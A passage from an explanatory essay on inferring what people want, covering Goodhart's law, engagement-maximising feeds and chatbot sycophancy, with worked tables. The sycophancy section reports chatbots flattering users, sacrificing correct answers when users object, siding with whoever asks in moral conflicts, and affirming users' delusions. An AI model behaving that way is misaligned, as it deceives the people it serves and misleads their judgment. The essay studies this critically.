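All of this assumes that the woman has a definite preference that the learner can get right or wrong. The researcher Charlie Steiner rejects this assumption in *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last essay in a series on learning human values. He argues that people are physical systems, and that anyone who describes such a system as wanting things has to choose a way of modelling it. Several models may fit equally well, and none of them has to be the true one, so on this view the learner has no hidden "True Values" to recover.

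Steiner distinguishes two versions of Goodhart's law. In the absolute version, a person has fixed values, a learner aims at an approximation of them, and strong optimisation drives the two apart. In the relative version, people can only compare one inferred set of values with another. A learner then does badly if it models people in ways they would object to, or if it brings about situations so strange that different models of their values no longer agree.

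The woman who picks candy 70% of the time shows what this would mean in practice. A program could score each food under both explanations of her choices and look for one that does reasonably well on each:

| | If she wants both, with a weight of 0.44 on sweetness | If she wants only nutrition |
|---|---|---|
| Candy | 1.49 | 0.30 |
| Dried figs | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| Lentils | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Figs are close enough to the best food under either explanation that the program doesn't have to decide which explanation is true.

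Steiner's argument is stronger for some desires than for others. If several models fit a person's behaviour, her wants are hard to infer, but there may still be a fact about what they are. The misinformed woman who stops buying candy as soon as she reads the label fairly clearly wanted nutrition. It is less clear that one exact weight on sweetness is right for a woman who has never thought about the matter. A commenter on Steiner's essay also points out that his advice to avoid strange situations can't always be followed, because new technology makes the future unlike the past and sometimes every option is strange.

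### Feeds that maximise engagement

Social media companies infer that people want whatever holds their attention. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side gets a value v from each item it still wants to see and gives up W by not doing something else. After each item, there is a chance q that it wants another. The impulsive side continues automatically with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the *moreishness* of the content. The expected benefit S to the reflective side and the expected number of items T are

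S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The first part of each formula covers the time when the reflective side is still interested, and the second covers the time when the user would like to stop but hasn't. If S would be negative, the reflective side stays away from the site altogether. With v = 2 and W = 1, for example:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
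|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| Much more moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.9 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A user who views 20 items may be getting twice the original benefit or none, and the company can't tell which from the length of the visit. If it maximises viewing by making the content more moreish, the user ends up gaining nothing. Engagement rises until that point, but if the content becomes any more moreish, the user quits. The company in this model wants to help its users, so the harm comes from how it infers what they want rather than from greed.

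Some moreish content can leave the user better off if more moreish content is also more valuable. The model also takes the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann say every learner needs a normative assumption of this kind, but a man who enjoys an aimless evening of videos might reject this one.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how far engagement on Twitter differs from what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking system had chosen and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. They rated each one and said whether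 they wanted to see more like it.

The tweets chosen by the ranking system expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. They also made people feel worse about that side, by 0.17 standard deviations. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the ranking system increased the time people spent on the site, but participants did not prefer the political tweets it chose. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking system to make people happier and less angry, since a company wants its users to return, but people reported more anger, sadness and anxiety as well as more happiness.

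This is good evidence that attention is a poor guide to what people say they want from political content. It doesn't show that what they say reflects what they want better than their attention does. Someone may say they don't want angry tweets because saying so sounds better. A third list, built from the tweets people said they valued, contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

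### Chatbots and approval

Chatbot developers often collect a more direct signal by asking people which of two answers they prefer. They then train the model to produce answers like the preferred one, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Approval is usually a reasonable cue that an answer is helpful, but people also approve of answers that agree with them or praise them. A writer who asks whether her novel is good presumably wants an accurate judgement, and praise is worth having only if it is deserved. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to give praise or agreement whether or not it is warranted.

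*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier evidence on sycophancy. In one set of human ratings, whether an answer matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. On average, 11 chatbot models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than human advisers did. In 48% of moral conflicts, the chatbots sided with whichever party was asking.

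According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training on approval makes a model more sycophantic if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among those that score highly. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers flatter the user. If 6 of the 10 that raters like best are flattering, training towards those 10 will increase flattery, but if only 3 are, it will reduce it. Training can therefore increase flattery even if raters don't favour flattering answers in general.

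The position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) recounts that OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its chatbot too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* cites a 2025 account from the company to support the view that short-term ratings had carried too much weight. The position paper also describes reports of people experiencing delusions whose chatbots kept affirming their interpretation of events, though such reports can't show how often this happens.

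But approval may not be where most sycophancy comes from. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training. The models first learned to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then to produce answers that raters preferred. Two of them had a further stage of training on problems with checkable answers. Averaged over the three models, the sycophancy scores were:

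| What the test measures | After predicting text | After imitating answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of examples may matter more than users' preferences.

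These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for a much larger model that a company trains on ratings from its own users. It is also consistent with the theory, in which approval increases flattery only under some conditions. But it does show that a system can learn to supply the signs of agreement without anyone rewarding it for them. People flatter each other in writing, and a model that imitates their writing can learn to do the same.

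### How each policy goes wrong

A designer who can't settle what a person wants still has to choose what the system does. The costs are easiest to compare for the woman and her food. The table shows how much she gets from each policy, as a share of what her favourite food would give her:

| What the program orders | If she wants sweetness | If she wants nutrition |
|---|---|---|
| Candy | 100% | 30% |
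| Lentils | 7% | 100% |
| Dried figs | 67% | 80% |
| The food she asks for, if her answer is right 90% of the time | 91% | 93% |

A preference learner that orders candy because a person usually chooses it supplies the cue, sweetness, rather than the nutrition it stands for. This respects what the person does, and it is right if they want sweetness. If they want nutrition and wrongly believe candy provides it, the mistake is hard to notice, because they keep choosing candy and never complain.

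A program that orders lentils for a woman who wants sweetness is paternalistic, because it overrides her choices for the sake of something she doesn't want. She will probably complain. But if the designer has decided in advance that she wants nutrition, the program can put every complaint down to bias. By Armstrong and Mindermann's result, that explanation will always fit, so nothing she does could correct the designer's mistake.

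Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) act out this dispute as an imaginary meeting at a technology company in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* One executive wants to go by what people do, and another by what they regret. A third would use the advice of psychologists and philosophers, and a colleague asks what gives them the right to decide how others should live. The third executive answers that almost everyone needs friends and good health. This is plausible, and it makes some assumed targets safer than others. But the fact that people need friends isn't enough for a program to infer whether a particular woman wants to go out tonight.

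Regret seems to be useful but fallible evidence of what a person wants. It is the person's own judgment, but as the same executive points out, people also regret choices that were better than the alternatives, because they never find out how the alternatives would have gone.

A learner might instead infer that people want only pleasure, which would explain why they choose candy, slot machines and flattery. But if "pleasure" means whatever explains a choice, this amounts to saying that people want to do whatever they do. The claim is testable if "pleasure" means a feeling that researchers can measure separately, but then it is false for people who care about latent variables. A program that acted on it would send a mother forged letters from her son if they cheered her up more than the real ones. This mistake gets worse as systems become better at producing feelings directly.

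The remaining policy is to stay uncertain and ask. Van Roy gives the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. A genie unsure what the king really wanted could have asked whether he meant food as well. Van Roy recommends asking wherever uncertainty about someone's wants creates a large risk, but notes that we still lack practical methods for doing so at scale.

Asking can also mislead. Lyngs and colleagues point out that answers depend on how a question presents the options and when someone asks it. People may also not know what they want, or may describe the person they would like to be. In the table, asking beats ordering figs by 13 to 24 percentage points, but questions take time, so asking is worthwhile only if that gain outweighs the bother to the woman. It probably does if the program asks once and remembers her answer, but probably not if it asks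 at every meal.

The wording of the question also matters. Asking "Would you like candy?" gives the misinformed woman no reason to change her answer, but first telling her how little nutrition candy contains does. If she finds candy hard to resist, the timing matters, because she may answer differently after dinner than when she is hungry in front of the screen. One of the imaginary executives suggests letting people reflect on what they want and then choose how the system should influence them. Steiner's view also supports this, because it lets people say how they want the system to model them. For example, a woman who tells the program to hide candy on weekdays is telling it to treat her weekday candy choices as mistakes.
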